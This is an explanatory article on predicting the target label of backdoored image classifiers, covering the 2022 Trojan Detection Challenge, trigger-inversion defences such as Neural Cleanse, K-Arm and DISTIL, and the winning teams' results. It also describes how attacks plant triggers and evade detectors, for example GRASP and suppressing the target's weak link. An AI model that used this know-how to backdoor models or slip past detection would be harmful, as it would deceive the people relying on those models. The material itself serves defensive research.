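# Predicting the target label of a trojaned neural network without knowing its trigger

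## The task and the 2022 challenge that posed it

Target label prediction is a security problem for image classifiers, neural networks that assign each picture one class from a fixed list. An attacker who controls the training of such a network, or part of its training data, can make it output a class of the attacker's choice whenever a picture contains a pattern the attacker has chosen. The network still classifies ordinary pictures correctly. The task is to name the attacker's class without access to the pattern. The Trojan Detection Challenge, a competition at the machine learning conference NeurIPS in 2022, had a track for this task. The best team named the right class for 98.6% of 1,000 test networks.

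### Backdoor, trigger and target label

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave an early example in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a network to classify US traffic signs as stop signs, speed-limit signs or warning signs. They copied training pictures of stop signs, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note at the bottom of each sign, labelled the copies "speed limit" and added them to the training data. The network's average accuracy on unaltered pictures was 89.3%, against 90.0% for a network trained without the altered copies. When the yellow square was present, it classified 90.3% of stop signs as speed-limit signs. The researchers then photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

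The hidden behaviour in this network is a backdoor, which many researchers call a trojan. The yellow square is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. A network with a backdoor is called trojaned, and one without is called clean. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) used "target label" in the same sense, to mean a label the attacker chooses. In its example, a face recognition system identifies anyone wearing a certain pair of glasses as one particular person.

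Someone who receives the traffic-sign network from a stranger might ask whether it is trojaned, which class the backdoor forces, and what the trigger looks like. The answers here are "yes", "speed limit" and "a yellow square at the bottom of the sign". Checking the network's accuracy on ordinary pictures answers none of these questions, because those pictures don't activate the backdoor. *The Trojan Detection Challenge* (Mazeika, Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the competition, treats the three questions as separate tasks. Detection requires a yes or no, target label prediction requires one class from the list, and trigger synthesis requires the location and shape of a trigger patch.

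A defender who had the complete trigger could find the target label by pasting the trigger onto a few pictures and checking the network's output. But a defender who knew only that the target label was "speed limit" could not infer that the trigger was a yellow square. Predicting the label is therefore never harder than reconstructing the whole trigger, and may be much easier. A predictor can succeed with a rough imitation of the trigger, or with some trace in the network's weights that is linked to the target class and has no visible form.

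### Why a defender would want the class

Mazeika and colleagues say a defender may want to go beyond detection to "mount a successful defense or understand the attacker's intentions". They do not elaborate, but the examples above illustrate both aims. A backdoor that makes a classifier read stop signs as speed-limit signs could send a car through a junction, while one that makes it read them as warning signs would suggest some other purpose. Chen and colleagues describe a company that replaces its badges with face recognition, where the target label would be an employee with access to most rooms. Security staff who learned that name would know whose privileges the attacker was after, and could require a second proof of identity from that employee while leaving the system running for everyone else.

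Knowing the target class does not repair the network. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) divide the possible responses into detection and mitigation, where mitigation means trying to remove the backdoor or weaken its effects. They write that mitigation always reduces accuracy on ordinary inputs somewhat and cannot guarantee that the whole backdoor is gone. A defender could use the target label to decide where to concentrate such a repair. The 2022 challenge did not measure whether this helps, because its score for this task counted only correct class names.

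The task also assumes that the network has been correctly identified as trojaned. A target label predictor has to return a class, so it will return one even for a clean network. This matters in practice, since Reese and colleagues report that false positives were a major problem throughout their programme. A badly trained network that keeps confusing two classes can resemble a trojaned one. A clean network can too, if someone has found an adversarial example for it, which is an input altered after training so that the network misclassifies it.

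### The formal task

Let f be a classifier that maps an image x to one of K classes, and let T(x) be the same image with the trigger inserted. For a patch trigger, T replaces the pixels in a small region and leaves the rest alone. For a whole-image trigger it mixes a pattern k into every pixel. Chen and colleagues, who introduced this blended form, write the mixture as

T(x) = α·k + (1 − α)·x,

where α, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the pattern shows. Their patterns were a Hello Kitty cartoon and an image of random noise. At a small α the pattern is hard for a person to notice.

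All the backdoors in the challenge were all-to-one. In such a network, f(T(x)) is the same class y for nearly every image x, while f(x), without the trigger, is still the correct class. The Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks* page defines the target label as the label that the network "switches to predicting when given an image with the trigger inserted".

Entrants received a set of pairs (fᵢ, yᵢ), each consisting of a trojaned network and its target label. From these they built a predictor h that takes an unseen trojaned network f and returns a class h(f). The score was accuracy:

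accuracy = (number of test networks with h(fᵢ) = yᵢ) ÷ (number of test networks).

This is ordinary classification with many classes, except that each example to classify is itself a neural network.

The all-to-one condition guarantees that a network has a single target label, but many backdoors do not meet it. The stop-sign backdoor acts on only one class. Gu and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits so that the trigger moved every digit up by one, which makes every class a target. Reese and colleagues distinguish global triggers, which send any class to one target, from class-conditional triggers, which work only on images of a particular source class. Some of the networks in their programme held as many as four triggers, each with its own source and target. The full answer for such a network would be a list of source and target pairs, which a predictor built for the 2022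 task cannot output.

### The networks

The organisers trained 2,000 trojaned networks for the track and split them into 500 for training, 500 for validation and 1,000 for the final test. They divided each set evenly among four image datasets common in backdoor research, and chose a network type to suit each dataset.

| Image dataset | Contents | Classes | Network type | Test networks | Expected correct by guessing |
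|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 10 | convolutional network, 5 layers | 250 | 25 |
| CIFAR-10 | small colour photographs | 10 | Wide Residual Network | 250 | 25 |
| CIFAR-100 | small colour photographs | 100 | Wide Residual Network | 250 | 2.5 |
| GTSRB | German road signs | 43 | Vision Transformer | 250 | 5.8 |

A convolutional network slides small filters across the picture. A Wide Residual Network is a larger convolutional network with shortcut connections that skip layers. A Vision Transformer cuts the picture into tiles and computes how each tile relates to the others. A method that works directly on the weights must therefore handle three quite different arrangements of numbers. The pictures are all small. Those in CIFAR-10 are 32 by 32 pixels (Krizhevsky, *The CIFAR-10 dataset*), and the organisers shrank the road signs to the same size.

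Half the networks had patch triggers and half had whole-image triggers. Each patch was a block of random black and white pixels, and its size and position varied between networks. The whole-image triggers were random colour noise, with a separate value for every pixel and colour channel. The organisers drew each target label at random, so neither the trigger's appearance nor the labels of other networks help predict it. They also made the trojaned networks resemble clean ones so that the well-known detectors of the time would do worse on them.

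### What guessing would score

The number of classes sets the floor against which to read any result. A predictor that ignores the network and picks a class uniformly at random is right one time in ten on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, one time in a hundred on CIFAR-100 and one time in 43 on GTSRB. Each dataset supplies a quarter of the test networks, so the expected accuracy is

(1/10 + 1/10 + 1/100 + 1/43) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.058,

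or about 5.8%. That is some 58 networks out of 1,000, and luck would rarely shift the count by more than about 15 in either direction. Always naming the same class would do no better on average, because the target labels are random. In the detection task, by comparison, a coin toss is right half the time.

Overall accuracy can hide poor results on some datasets. A predictor that was perfect on the two ten-class datasets and guessed on the others would still score about 51%, so the organisers also computed accuracy for each dataset separately. They would have used accuracy on CIFAR-10 to break ties, but according to Mazeika and colleagues they did not need to.

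### What entrants had to work with

Entrants were not given the triggers, but they had the networks themselves, including the weights. The dataset for this track, released in September 2022, was an 8.3 GB download. Entrants could run a network on any picture they liked, compute how its output changed with each pixel, or study the weights without running it. They could also use the ordinary image datasets without limit. In the Trojan Detection Challenge's *FAQ*, the organisers explain that they did not consider a cap on clean images very relevant or realistic. Teams could also combine the network collections of different tracks, according to the same page.

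The 500 labelled networks are the least realistic part of this setup. A company that has downloaded one suspicious model will probably have its weights and some suitable images, but probably not a collection of similar trojaned networks with known target labels. To encourage methods that need less data, the challenge offered a $500 prize for the best team whose method used 50 or fewer training networks. mmazeika (2022) invited applications for it in *Submission form to be considered for Most Data-Efficient awards*.

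The 500 training networks come to 125 per image dataset, or about a dozen for each possible target label on MNIST, three on GTSRB and 1.25 on CIFAR-100. If the target labels are chosen at random, about 28 of the 100 CIFAR-100 classes should never appear as targets in the training set. A learner that treats the classes as unrelated categories and needs examples of each could not learn to predict those 28. A method for CIFAR-100 therefore needs some procedure that works the same way for every class, such as checking each one in turn for signs of a backdoor.

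### The rules

The rules on the competition's home page, Trojan Detection Challenge (2022), forbade training additional networks from scratch, so as not to favour teams with more computing power. Teams therefore could not make up the shortage by training thousands more trojaned networks with known target labels, which pushed them towards methods that need few labelled examples or none. They could still partly get around the shortage by using statistics of the unlabelled validation and test networks as a group, for instance by clustering the networks or by training on a method's own predictions as provisional labels.

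The organisers added another rule after a participant found a loophole in the detection track's validation networks. Co-organiser Mantas Mazeika, posting as mmazeika (2022), announced it in *Addition to the competition rules* on 20 July 2022, the day after the validation phase opened. The rule banned, in every track, features that were clearly by-products of how the organisers had made the files. Their examples were differences in Python classes (the templates from which a program builds a network) and a counter that some network layers keep of the data batches they have processed. Such features might sort the files correctly, but they would not help a defender detect backdoors, because an attacker could easily erase them. Teams could still use anything they derived from the trained weights.

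Limits on submissions made it hard to tune a method to the test set. Teams could submit five sets of predictions a day for the validation networks and see their scores on a public leaderboard. For the test networks, each team could make only five submissions in total, over one week in October (mmazeika, 2022, *Test phase has started*). The scores stayed hidden during that week, and each team's best submission decided its rank.

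The organisers relied largely on trust to enforce the ban on extra training, because they could not monitor what teams did on their own machines. To be eligible for a share of the competition's $50,000 prize pool, winners had to hand over their methods, code and models, and the organisers checked by hand that the code followed the rules.

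## Searching for a trigger class by class

For each class in turn, the defender uses optimisation to construct a pattern that makes the network output that class whatever the picture shows. Researchers call this trigger inversion. The defender then compares how hard each class was to force. In a trojaned network, the target class should be much easier to force than the others, because the attacker has trained a shortcut to it. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) turned this idea into a working method, and much of the later work modifies that method.

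### One search per class

Neural Cleanse needs the network's weights and a set of correctly labelled clean pictures. For a candidate class t, it searches for a mask m and a pattern d. The pattern holds a colour for every pixel. The mask holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel, where 0 leaves the pixel as it was and 1 replaces it with the pattern's colour. The altered picture is (1 − m)·x + m·d, and the search minimises

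loss(t, f((1 − m)·x + m·d)) + λ·|m|₁

over the clean pictures x. The first term is large when the network outputs some class other than t. In the second term, |m|₁ is the sum of all the mask values, so a mask that replaces 16 pixels and leaves the rest alone has size 16. The number λ sets how heavily a large mask counts. The search computes how the total would change with each mask value and colour, shifts them all slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. This works because pixel values vary continuously, which words do not. Wang and colleagues adjusted λ along the way so that the final pattern sent more than 99% of the clean pictures to t.

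Suppose the attacker's trigger is a white square of 4 by 4 pixels. For the true target label, the smallest sufficient mask should be no larger than about 16, because the attacker's own square already forces the class. A clean class has no such shortcut. A pattern that forces it has to outweigh the real features of every other class at once. On road signs, that means making stop signs, speed limits and warning triangles all register as one particular sign. Wang and colleagues' expectation amounts to

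δₜ ≤ |T| ≪ δᵢ for every clean class i,

where δ is the size of the smallest mask that forces a class and |T| is the size of the trigger. The left-hand inequality holds for any trigger that works. The right-hand one is an assumption about attackers, who want small triggers, and about clean classes, which should be hard to force. The search may also stop short of the smallest mask, and then it can miss the attacker's shortcut.

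After finding a mask size for every class, Wang and colleagues test for outliers with the median absolute deviation. They take the median of the mask sizes, compute each size's distance from it, and take the median of those distances. They multiply the result by 1.4826, which makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. A class's anomaly index is its distance from the median divided by this scaled deviation. They treat a class with an index above 2 as an outlier, and count it as a sign of a backdoor only if its mask is unusually small.

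In an invented example, ten classes have mask sizes of 60, 55, 72, 64, 58, 12, 66, 70, 61 and 57. The median is 60.5. The distances from it are 0.5, 5.5, 11.5, 3.5, 2.5, 48.5, 5.5, 9.5, 0.5 and 3.5. Their median is 4.5, which scales to 6.67. The sixth class therefore has an index of 48.5 ÷ 6.67, or about 7.3, and no other class reaches 2.

Defenders use the threshold of 2 to decide whether a network is trojaned. A defender who already knows that it is can ignore the threshold and name the class with the smallest mask. If the sixth class had needed a mask of size 50, its index would have been 1.6, below the threshold, but its mask would still have been the smallest.

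In Wang and colleagues' own experiments, the ranking did better than the threshold. In all six trojaned networks they tested, the true target had a smaller mask than any clean class. The threshold also flagged some clean classes: 23 in a network that recognizes the faces of 1,283 people, and one in another face recognition network.

The search can identify the target class even when the pattern it recovers is wrong. For a road-sign network with a trigger of size 16, it returned a mask of size 14.7 in the same place. But for a face network with a square trigger of size 3,481, it returned a mask of size 311 in a different part of the image, and still identified the target.

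### When the smallest mask belongs to a clean class

A clean class can have its own small forcing pattern. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (2022), Tao, Shen and colleagues give the example of someone who wears the same unusual glasses in all their photographs in a clean face dataset. The glasses alone may then be enough to make the network predict that person. In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021), Shen, Liu and colleagues found a clean road-sign network in which a few pixels resembling the symbol on one sign made the network mistake a similar sign for it. They add that such confusion is rare in searches for all-to-one backdoors. A pattern that makes the network confuse two similar signs usually has little effect on how it classifies the others.

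Shen and colleagues also measured how often the true target has the smallest trigger, using their improved search on 400 trojaned networks from four rounds of the US programme TrojAI. After a brief initial search, the true target had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of the networks. The share levelled off at around 90%, so predicting the class with the smallest trigger would still have been wrong for about a tenth of them. Some of the backdoors affected only certain source classes, so the figure is not limited to all-to-one backdoors.

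Large triggers also weaken the assumption. Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on road-sign pictures of 32 by 32 pixels, and beyond 14 by 14 pixels the target's mask size could not be distinguished from those of the clean classes. A trigger blended over the whole image may be barely visible to a person and still have a larger mask size than that square. Blending at strength α is equivalent to a Neural Cleanse pattern with a mask value of α at every pixel, so at α = 0.2 the mask size is 0.2 × 1,024, or about 205, compared with 196 for the 14 by 14 square.

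The search can still work against whole-image triggers, because a smaller pattern may activate the same backdoor. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis observed this for faint triggers with a large total size in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set* (2020). *DISTIL* (Mirzaei, Taghavi and colleagues, 2025) reports that, among networks trained on the GTSRB road signs, Neural Cleanse identified the target class for 65% of those with patch triggers and 65% of those with blended triggers. The rate was only 20% when the trigger was a wave-like distortion of the whole picture, and 25% when it was a slight warping. A warp moves pixels by an amount that depends on their position, and no fixed mask and pattern can reproduce that on every picture.

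Other searches drop the small mask. Xiang and colleagues look for the smallest change to add to the pixels, of any shape and in any position. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies a class-by-class search to CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text labels. It lets every pixel change by up to 4/255 of the brightness range. Since all the candidate patterns have the same size limit, it optimises how far the candidate class's score exceeds the highest score among the other classes.

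The shape of the trigger still matters in recent work. InverTune, a defence for networks like CLIP, identifies the target by constructing a small patch and seeing which class the network outputs most often. *GARD* (2026) describes a test in which the attack's target was "banana", but InverTune identified it as "screen" after the researchers changed only the trigger's structure. When they supplied the correct class by hand, the rest of the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 93.77% to 3.45%.

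An attacker can also interfere with the search directly. Reese and colleagues describe an attack called GRASP, which exploits the search's reliance on gradients. In many trojaned networks, the output changes gradually as a picture becomes less like one with the trigger, so a search that gets close to the trigger can follow the gradient to it. GRASP trains the network to make this change much more abrupt.

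### Choosing where to search

A full search for every class is slow. Wang and colleagues needed 14.6 seconds per class on the face network with 1,283 people, or 5.2 hours in all. They cut this to 1.3 hours by stopping every search early, then finishing it only for the 100 classes with the smallest masks and a random sample of the others. But the true target's mask may not be among the smallest early in the search. Shen and colleagues show a 14-class network whose true target was not among the five smallest after ten steps, so keeping only those five would have discarded it.

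*ABS* (Liu, Lee and colleagues, 2019), short for Artificial Brain Stimulation, starts inside the network instead. It assumes that the backdoor runs through one or a few neurons, the network's small computing units. It feeds in a clean picture and raises the value of one neuron step by step while holding the others in that layer at their normal values. If this raises the score of the same class whatever the picture shows, ABS marks the neuron as suspicious and the class as the candidate target.

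ABS then constructs a trigger for each suspect neuron. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), it optimises the trigger to activate that neuron strongly, disturb the other neurons in the layer as little as possible, and stay small. Finally, ABS tests each trigger on real pictures. *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) reports that ABS takes the ten most suspicious neurons and that its released code classifies a network as backdoored if a trigger succeeds on more than 88% of pictures.

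Liu and colleagues report detection rates above 90% in most cases with only one picture per class. But the method assumes that a backdoor works through a single neuron, and *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (2020) notes that an attacker can evade it with a spread-out trigger that works through a group of neurons. ABS can also miss a backdoor that does run through one neuron if that neuron isn't on the shortlist. In one TrojAI network, Shen and colleagues found the compromised neuron in 134th place, and ABS examined only the top ten.

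Their own method, K-Arm, doesn't commit to a shortlist. It treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler facing several slot machines with unknown payouts must divide a limited number of pulls between the best machine so far and the rest. Each class is a machine, and each pull is a short run of optimisation to shrink that class's trigger while keeping it effective on at least 99% of pictures.

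K-Arm first gives every class two pulls, then picks one class at a time. With probability 0.7 it picks the class with the best score, and with probability 0.3 it picks one at random, so a class whose trigger shrinks slowly at first can still be chosen. The score is the sum of how quickly the class's trigger has been shrinking and a constant divided by the trigger's current size. The rate of shrinkage dominates early on, while triggers are large, and the size term dominates once the shrinking slows. In one network, the true target had a larger trigger than many clean classes until the fifth round, but its trigger kept shrinking after theirs had stalled.

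A quick check can remove most classes before any search begins. Because the altered training pictures come from many classes, the network also learns a weak link between the target and their ordinary content, so the target's score tends to be somewhat high even on clean pictures. K-Arm keeps only the classes whose score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of clean pictures. On ImageNet, a dataset with 1,000 classes, this left about 20 to search. An attacker can train the network to suppress the weak link. When Shen and colleagues did so, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 40%, but the networks' accuracy on clean pictures also fell, from 80.0% to 65.5%.

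### Changing what the search measures

Tao and colleagues kept the class-by-class search but replaced its mask. In Neural Cleanse, the change to a pixel depends on its mask value multiplied by its colour. Where the mask value is close to 0, changing the colour has almost no effect, so the search has little information about which colour would help. It can end in a poor solution with many faint changes that it can neither remove nor improve.

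Their method, known as PixelBackdoor, gives each pixel colour two adjustable numbers, one for making it brighter and one for making it darker:

change = max · ½(tanh(b₊) + 1) − max · ½(tanh(b₋) + 1),

where max is the largest pixel value. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat at both ends. When b₊ and b₋ are both strongly negative, the pixel does not change, and small adjustments to either number leave it unchanged. The search can therefore leave most pixels alone and still alter a few of them strongly. On a clean CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse changed 725 pixels to turn planes into dogs and succeeded on 66% of pictures. PixelBackdoor changed 39 and succeeded on 83%.

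Finding smaller triggers improves the ranking of possible target labels only if the true target's trigger shrinks more than those of the clean classes, and the plane-to-dog example comes from a network with no backdoor. In Mirzaei and colleagues' comparison on GTSRB, Neural Cleanse and PixelBackdoor each identified the correct target class for an average of 42% of networks across eleven kinds of attack, compared with 2.3% for random guessing.

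Zhang, Mian and colleagues (2020), in *Cassandra*, changed the quantity used for the ranking. A small pattern means little if it rarely works, so they divide its size by its success rate:

attack difficulty = E ÷ S,

where E is the sum of the absolute pixel changes and S is the share of pictures that the pattern sends to the candidate class. A pattern of size 20 that works on 80% of pictures has a difficulty of 25, while one of size 15 that works on 30% has a difficulty of 50. Ranking by size alone would put the second pattern first. To save time, they build the patterns with the fast gradient sign method, which moves every pixel by the same amount in whichever direction favours the candidate class.

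Cassandra predicts the target in two stages. A separate neural network first estimates the probability that the model under test is trojaned, using patterns that disrupt its classifications in general. For models that look trojaned, the second stage computes the attack difficulty of every class and applies the median-absolute-deviation test. Zhang and colleagues measured target class accuracy without the first stage, with it, and with the correct trojaned-or-clean label in its place.

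| Collection of networks | Classes | Without first stage | With first stage | With correct answer supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 76.1% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| TrojAI Round 0 | 5 | 72.5% | 94.7% | 98.8% |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 5 | 70.0% | 88.1% | 91.7% |

The last column is the closest to target label prediction, in which the defender knows that the network is trojaned. The collections have only five or ten classes, so random guessing would score 20% or 10%. Zhang and colleagues also say that all the Round 0 backdoors have class 0 as their target. The second stage does not learn from known target labels, so it cannot exploit this, but the 98.8% is little evidence of how the method would do with other targets.

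### Backdoors with one source class

All these searches take much longer if the backdoor affects pictures of only one class. A search for a pattern that works on every sign will miss one that works only on stop signs, so the defender has to test each pair of source and target classes separately. A network with K classes has K × (K − 1) such pairs. With 100 classes, that means 9,900 searches instead of the 100 needed for an all-to-one backdoor, or 40 hours instead of 24 minutes at 14.6 seconds per search. Shen and colleagues report that Neural Cleanse took two weeks to scan one ImageNet network for backdoors of this kind. Wang and colleagues suggested that a divide-and-conquer search could reduce the extra computation, but left its evaluation to later work.

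Testing pairs also produces more false positives, since two similar classes are easy to confuse. K-Arm therefore checks each pair in both directions. If a small pattern turns class A into class B and an equally small one turns B into A, the two classes are probably just similar. An attacker usually trains only one direction, so a real backdoor should need a smaller pattern in that direction than in the other. This check raised K-Arm's detection accuracy from about 78% to 89%, averaged over three TrojAI rounds. A related tool, Ex-Ray, compares the neurons a recovered trigger acts through with those that normally distinguish the two classes, and rejects the trigger if they are largely the same. According to Reese and colleagues, adding Ex-Ray to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%.

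### Building triggers with an image generator

Mirzaei and colleagues argue that searches over raw pixels often find adversarial noise, patterns that would also fool a clean network. Their method, DISTIL, restricts the search with a diffusion model, an image generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. The generator was trained beforehand on ordinary images and needs no pictures from the suspect network's dataset.

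For each pair of source and target classes, DISTIL starts the generator from noise. At each of 50 steps, it adjusts the image to raise the suspect network's probability for the target class relative to the source class, and adds a little random noise to break up patterns that depend on exact pixel values. It accepts the finished image as a candidate trigger if the network assigns it to the target class with high confidence, for example 95%. Otherwise it tries again, up to five times.

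The next stage does need real images, because DISTIL adds each candidate trigger to held-out images of the source class and computes the average probability of the target minus that of the source. The predicted target label is the target in the source-target pair with the highest result. A faster version tests each target with only one source, the class whose internal features are least similar to the target's. In TrojAI's Round 11, where networks have up to 130 classes, the fast version took 0.2 hours on average and the full version took 14.4 hours, according to the supplement to *DISTIL*.

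When used to detect whether a network is trojaned, DISTIL averaged 88.5% on BackdoorBench, a public collection of attacks and defences, and 81.4% on TrojAI. K-Arm scored higher in three of the six TrojAI rounds.

DISTIL's accuracy at naming the target class is lower. On GTSRB networks with all-to-one backdoors, Mirzaei and colleagues report 72.0% overall, ranging from 65% to 85% depending on the attack. The closest competitor, BTI-DBF, which tries to separate a network's normal features from those of the backdoor, averaged 65%. The comparison used only the triggers that each method produced and left out its other components, which may disadvantage some older methods. The accuracies for individual attacks are all multiples of 5%, which would fit a test of 20 networks per attack. If so, DISTIL's lead over BTI-DBF on any one attack is at most three networks.

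## What the 2022 competition found

Three teams named the target label correctly for more than 95% of the 1,000 test networks. The organisers also ran three earlier methods as baselines, and the best of these reached 55.7%. Mazeika and colleagues report the following scores:

| Entry | Accuracy | Errors in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| HRI (team) | 98.6% | 14 |
| PurdueRutgers (team) | 96.2% | 38 |
| Exness (team) | 95.5% | 45 |
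| Neural Cleanse (baseline) | 55.7% | 443 |
| ABS (baseline) | 41.6% | 584 |
| MNTD (baseline) | 28.6% | 714 |

Neural Cleanse and ABS search each suspect network for a trigger. MNTD (Meta Neural Trojan Detection) is a meta-network, a model that takes another network as its input and learns from examples with known answers. Even MNTD got 286 networks right, about five times as many as the roughly 58 expected from random guessing.

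### How much the scores can bear

HRI made 24 fewer errors than PurdueRutgers. If the two teams' errors were independent, this difference would typically vary by about 7 between samples of 1,000 test networks, so HRI's lead is well outside sampling noise. PurdueRutgers made only 7 fewer errors than Exness, and the typical variation there is about 9, so we cannot tell from these totals which of the two had the better method, though a network-by-network comparison might settle it. If Exness also failed on all 38 networks that PurdueRutgers got wrong, its 7 additional errors would be hard to explain by chance.

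The gaps between the baselines are 141 and 130 networks, far more than sampling noise could explain. MNTD's score also depends on the random values its training starts from. A participant asked about this for the detection track in a forum thread (ildefons, 2022, *my baseline score < leaderboard baseline score*). An organiser replied that the variation shouldn't exceed a few percentage points, which would not close a gap of 13 points.

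The organisers computed accuracy separately for each image dataset, but their paper gives only the overall figures. We can still use these to work out a minimum accuracy for each dataset. Each dataset supplied 250 test networks, and HRI made 14 errors in total. Even if all 14 fell on one dataset, HRI would have been right on 236 of that dataset's 250 networks, so it scored at least 94.4% on every dataset, including CIFAR-100, where guessing scores 1%. The same calculation gives at least 84.8% for PurdueRutgers and 82.0% for Exness.

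Target label prediction also works for both kinds of trigger. About 500 of the test networks had whole-image triggers, so HRI named the target class for at least 97.2% of those and PurdueRutgers for at least 92.4%. Searches for a small patch should struggle with such triggers, but these teams evidently found a way to handle them.

The baseline scores are a less reliable basis for comparison. Neural Cleanse was originally written for a different software library, so the organisers wrote their own version, and they adapted ABS because its code ran only on certain kinds of network. When *Primary Round Concluded* (mmazeika, 2022) described these changes, the organisers had not yet asked the original researchers to check the new versions. The organisers had also trained the challenge networks to evade detectors of this kind. They fine-tuned each trojaned network from a clean one, penalised it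 for differing from clean networks, and trained it to ignore patterns that resembled the trigger without matching it. The score of 55.7% therefore comes from one implementation of Neural Cleanse, tested on networks trained to evade such detectors.

### Why MNTD came last

*Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) presents MNTD, a method for detecting trojaned networks. MNTD feeds every network the same set of queries, which are artificial images that start out as random noise. The network returns one score per class for each query, and MNTD joins all the scores into a single list, so ten queries and ten classes give 100 numbers. MNTD trains a small two-layer classifier to turn this list into a score for how likely the network is to be trojaned.

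Random images would reveal little, because a trojaned network behaves like a clean one on most inputs. MNTD therefore adjusts the queries as well as the classifier. For each training network, it computes how the classifier's error would change with every pixel of every query, then shifts the pixels to reduce the error. After many rounds, trojaned and clean networks tend to give different scores on the queries. This process requires access to the training networks' weights, but the defender can then examine a new network just by running it on the finished queries.

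For target label prediction, the organisers replaced the single output with one output per class. The prediction is the class with the highest output, and the rest of the method can stay the same.

Xu and colleagues trained their detector, MNTD, on 2,048 trojaned and 2,048 clean networks for each task, and its average AUROC was above 97%. AUROC is the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned network a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. In the challenge's detection track, MNTD's AUROC was only 63.4%.

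Having few training examples probably explains part of its low score on target labels. The track supplied 125 training networks per dataset, about a sixteenth as many trojaned networks as Xu and colleagues used. That averages about a dozen per class on MNIST and CIFAR-10 but only about one on CIFAR-100, where many classes have none.

MNTD's final layer has a separate set of weights for each target label, so training on a network with target label 3 does little to help it recognise target label 7. MNTD also has many values to adjust. Its ten colour queries of 32 by 32 pixels contain 30,720 values, and the classifier has its own weights as well. MNTD could easily fit the 125 training networks without learning anything that applies to new ones.

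Missing classes cannot fully explain MNTD's poor target-label predictions. MNTD got 286 networks right. Even if all of them were from the two ten-class datasets, its accuracy on those datasets would have been only 57%, with a dozen examples per class. MNTD also did poorly at detection, which has only two possible answers and therefore many more examples of each. The organisers tried to make the trojaned networks resemble clean ones, which probably lowered both scores.

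A method can make better use of the same examples by applying one scoring function to every class. Let z(f, c) be a set of measurements of network f that concern class c, such as the size of the smallest pattern that forces it. The predictor computes a score s for each class and names the highest:

h(f) = the class c with the largest s(z(f, c)).

Every labelled network now supplies one example of a target class and K − 1 examples of classes that are not targets. The 125 CIFAR-100 networks yield 125 positive and 12,375 negative examples, all used to fit the same function s. The resulting predictor can predict a class that was never a target in the training set. Neural Cleanse is the simplest case. Its z is the mask size and its s is the negative of z, so it needs no labelled networks.

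The baseline scores fit this account. mmazeika (2022) wrote in *Test Leaderboards Released & Workshop Schedule* that Neural Cleanse and ABS performed similarly to MNTD across the competition. They outperformed MNTD on target labels by 27 and 13 points. Both methods examine each class in the same way, and neither has to learn from examples what a particular target label looks like.

### How the winning teams did it

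The PurdueRutgers team combined parts of two class-by-class searches, K-Arm and PixelBackdoor. K-Arm searches more on the classes whose triggers are shrinking fastest, and PixelBackdoor changes how the search adjusts each pixel. Both belong to the same family as Neural Cleanse, but the team named the right class for 405 more networks than the Neural Cleanse baseline. Comparing how hard each class is to force therefore still worked despite the organisers' attempts to defeat it, at least with a better search.

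Tuning may account for some of the difference. Mazeika and colleagues write that such searches typically need no training networks but benefit from having their settings adjusted. A team could use the 500 labelled networks to see which settings ranked the true target first, then use the validation leaderboard to check those settings on other networks. A defender with a single suspicious model would have no labelled networks or leaderboard to tune with.

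HRI and Exness also used trigger inversion as part of their approach. The organisers' paper doesn't specify what HRI combined it with or how the team used the results to predict a class, so the published description of HRI's 98.6% method is too general to reproduce the method from. The team gave a ten-minute talk on its work at the competition workshop on 8 December 2022. NeurIPS's *Descriptions of winning methods* (2022) lists the talk without a written summary, but the Trojan Detection Challenge home page later linked to a recording of the workshop. Under the rules, winners could choose whether to release their code.

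Exness, a financial trading company, entered a team of three employees that placed third in this track. In the company's interview *What stands behind winning the Trojan Detection Challenge featured on the NeurIPS* (2022), team member Pavel Pleskov said that they worked on the tasks at the same time and that solving one helped with another. They ran all their experiments on one computer, which Pleskov had built for competitions. He said a laptop would not have been enough.

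Most winning teams in the competition used different methods for different datasets and types of network. They could do this because they knew in advance that every test network would be one of four kinds and had labelled examples of each. Mazeika and colleagues leave open whether a single method could do as well. The near-perfect scores show that the target label can be recovered from networks like these, but a defender who receives a new type of network would still lack a ready-made method.

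### What the weights reveal

Exness is better known for the method that won the detection track with an AUROC of 99.98%. The team reduced each network's weights to a list of simple summary statistics, computed for each layer, and trained simple regression models on these lists. Mazeika and colleagues report that the method performed well on the MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks. However, they describe it as a detector, so the team's 95.5% on target labels should not be credited to it.

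Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024) later obtained good results on the challenge's detection networks with another simple method, described in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*. They first kept the 25 groups of weights that best separated trojaned from clean networks, then the 1,000 individual weights that did so best. They trained a logistic regression on these weights, which multiplies each weight by a number, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

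Two networks can compute the same function with their internal units arranged differently, so the weights at position 500 in each may be unrelated. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights within each group from smallest to largest, so that position 500 always holds the 500th smallest weight. They had 250 labelled networks per dataset, half of them trojaned, and tested on a tenth of them at a time.

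| Networks trained on | AUROC, unsorted | AUROC, sorted |
|---|---|---|
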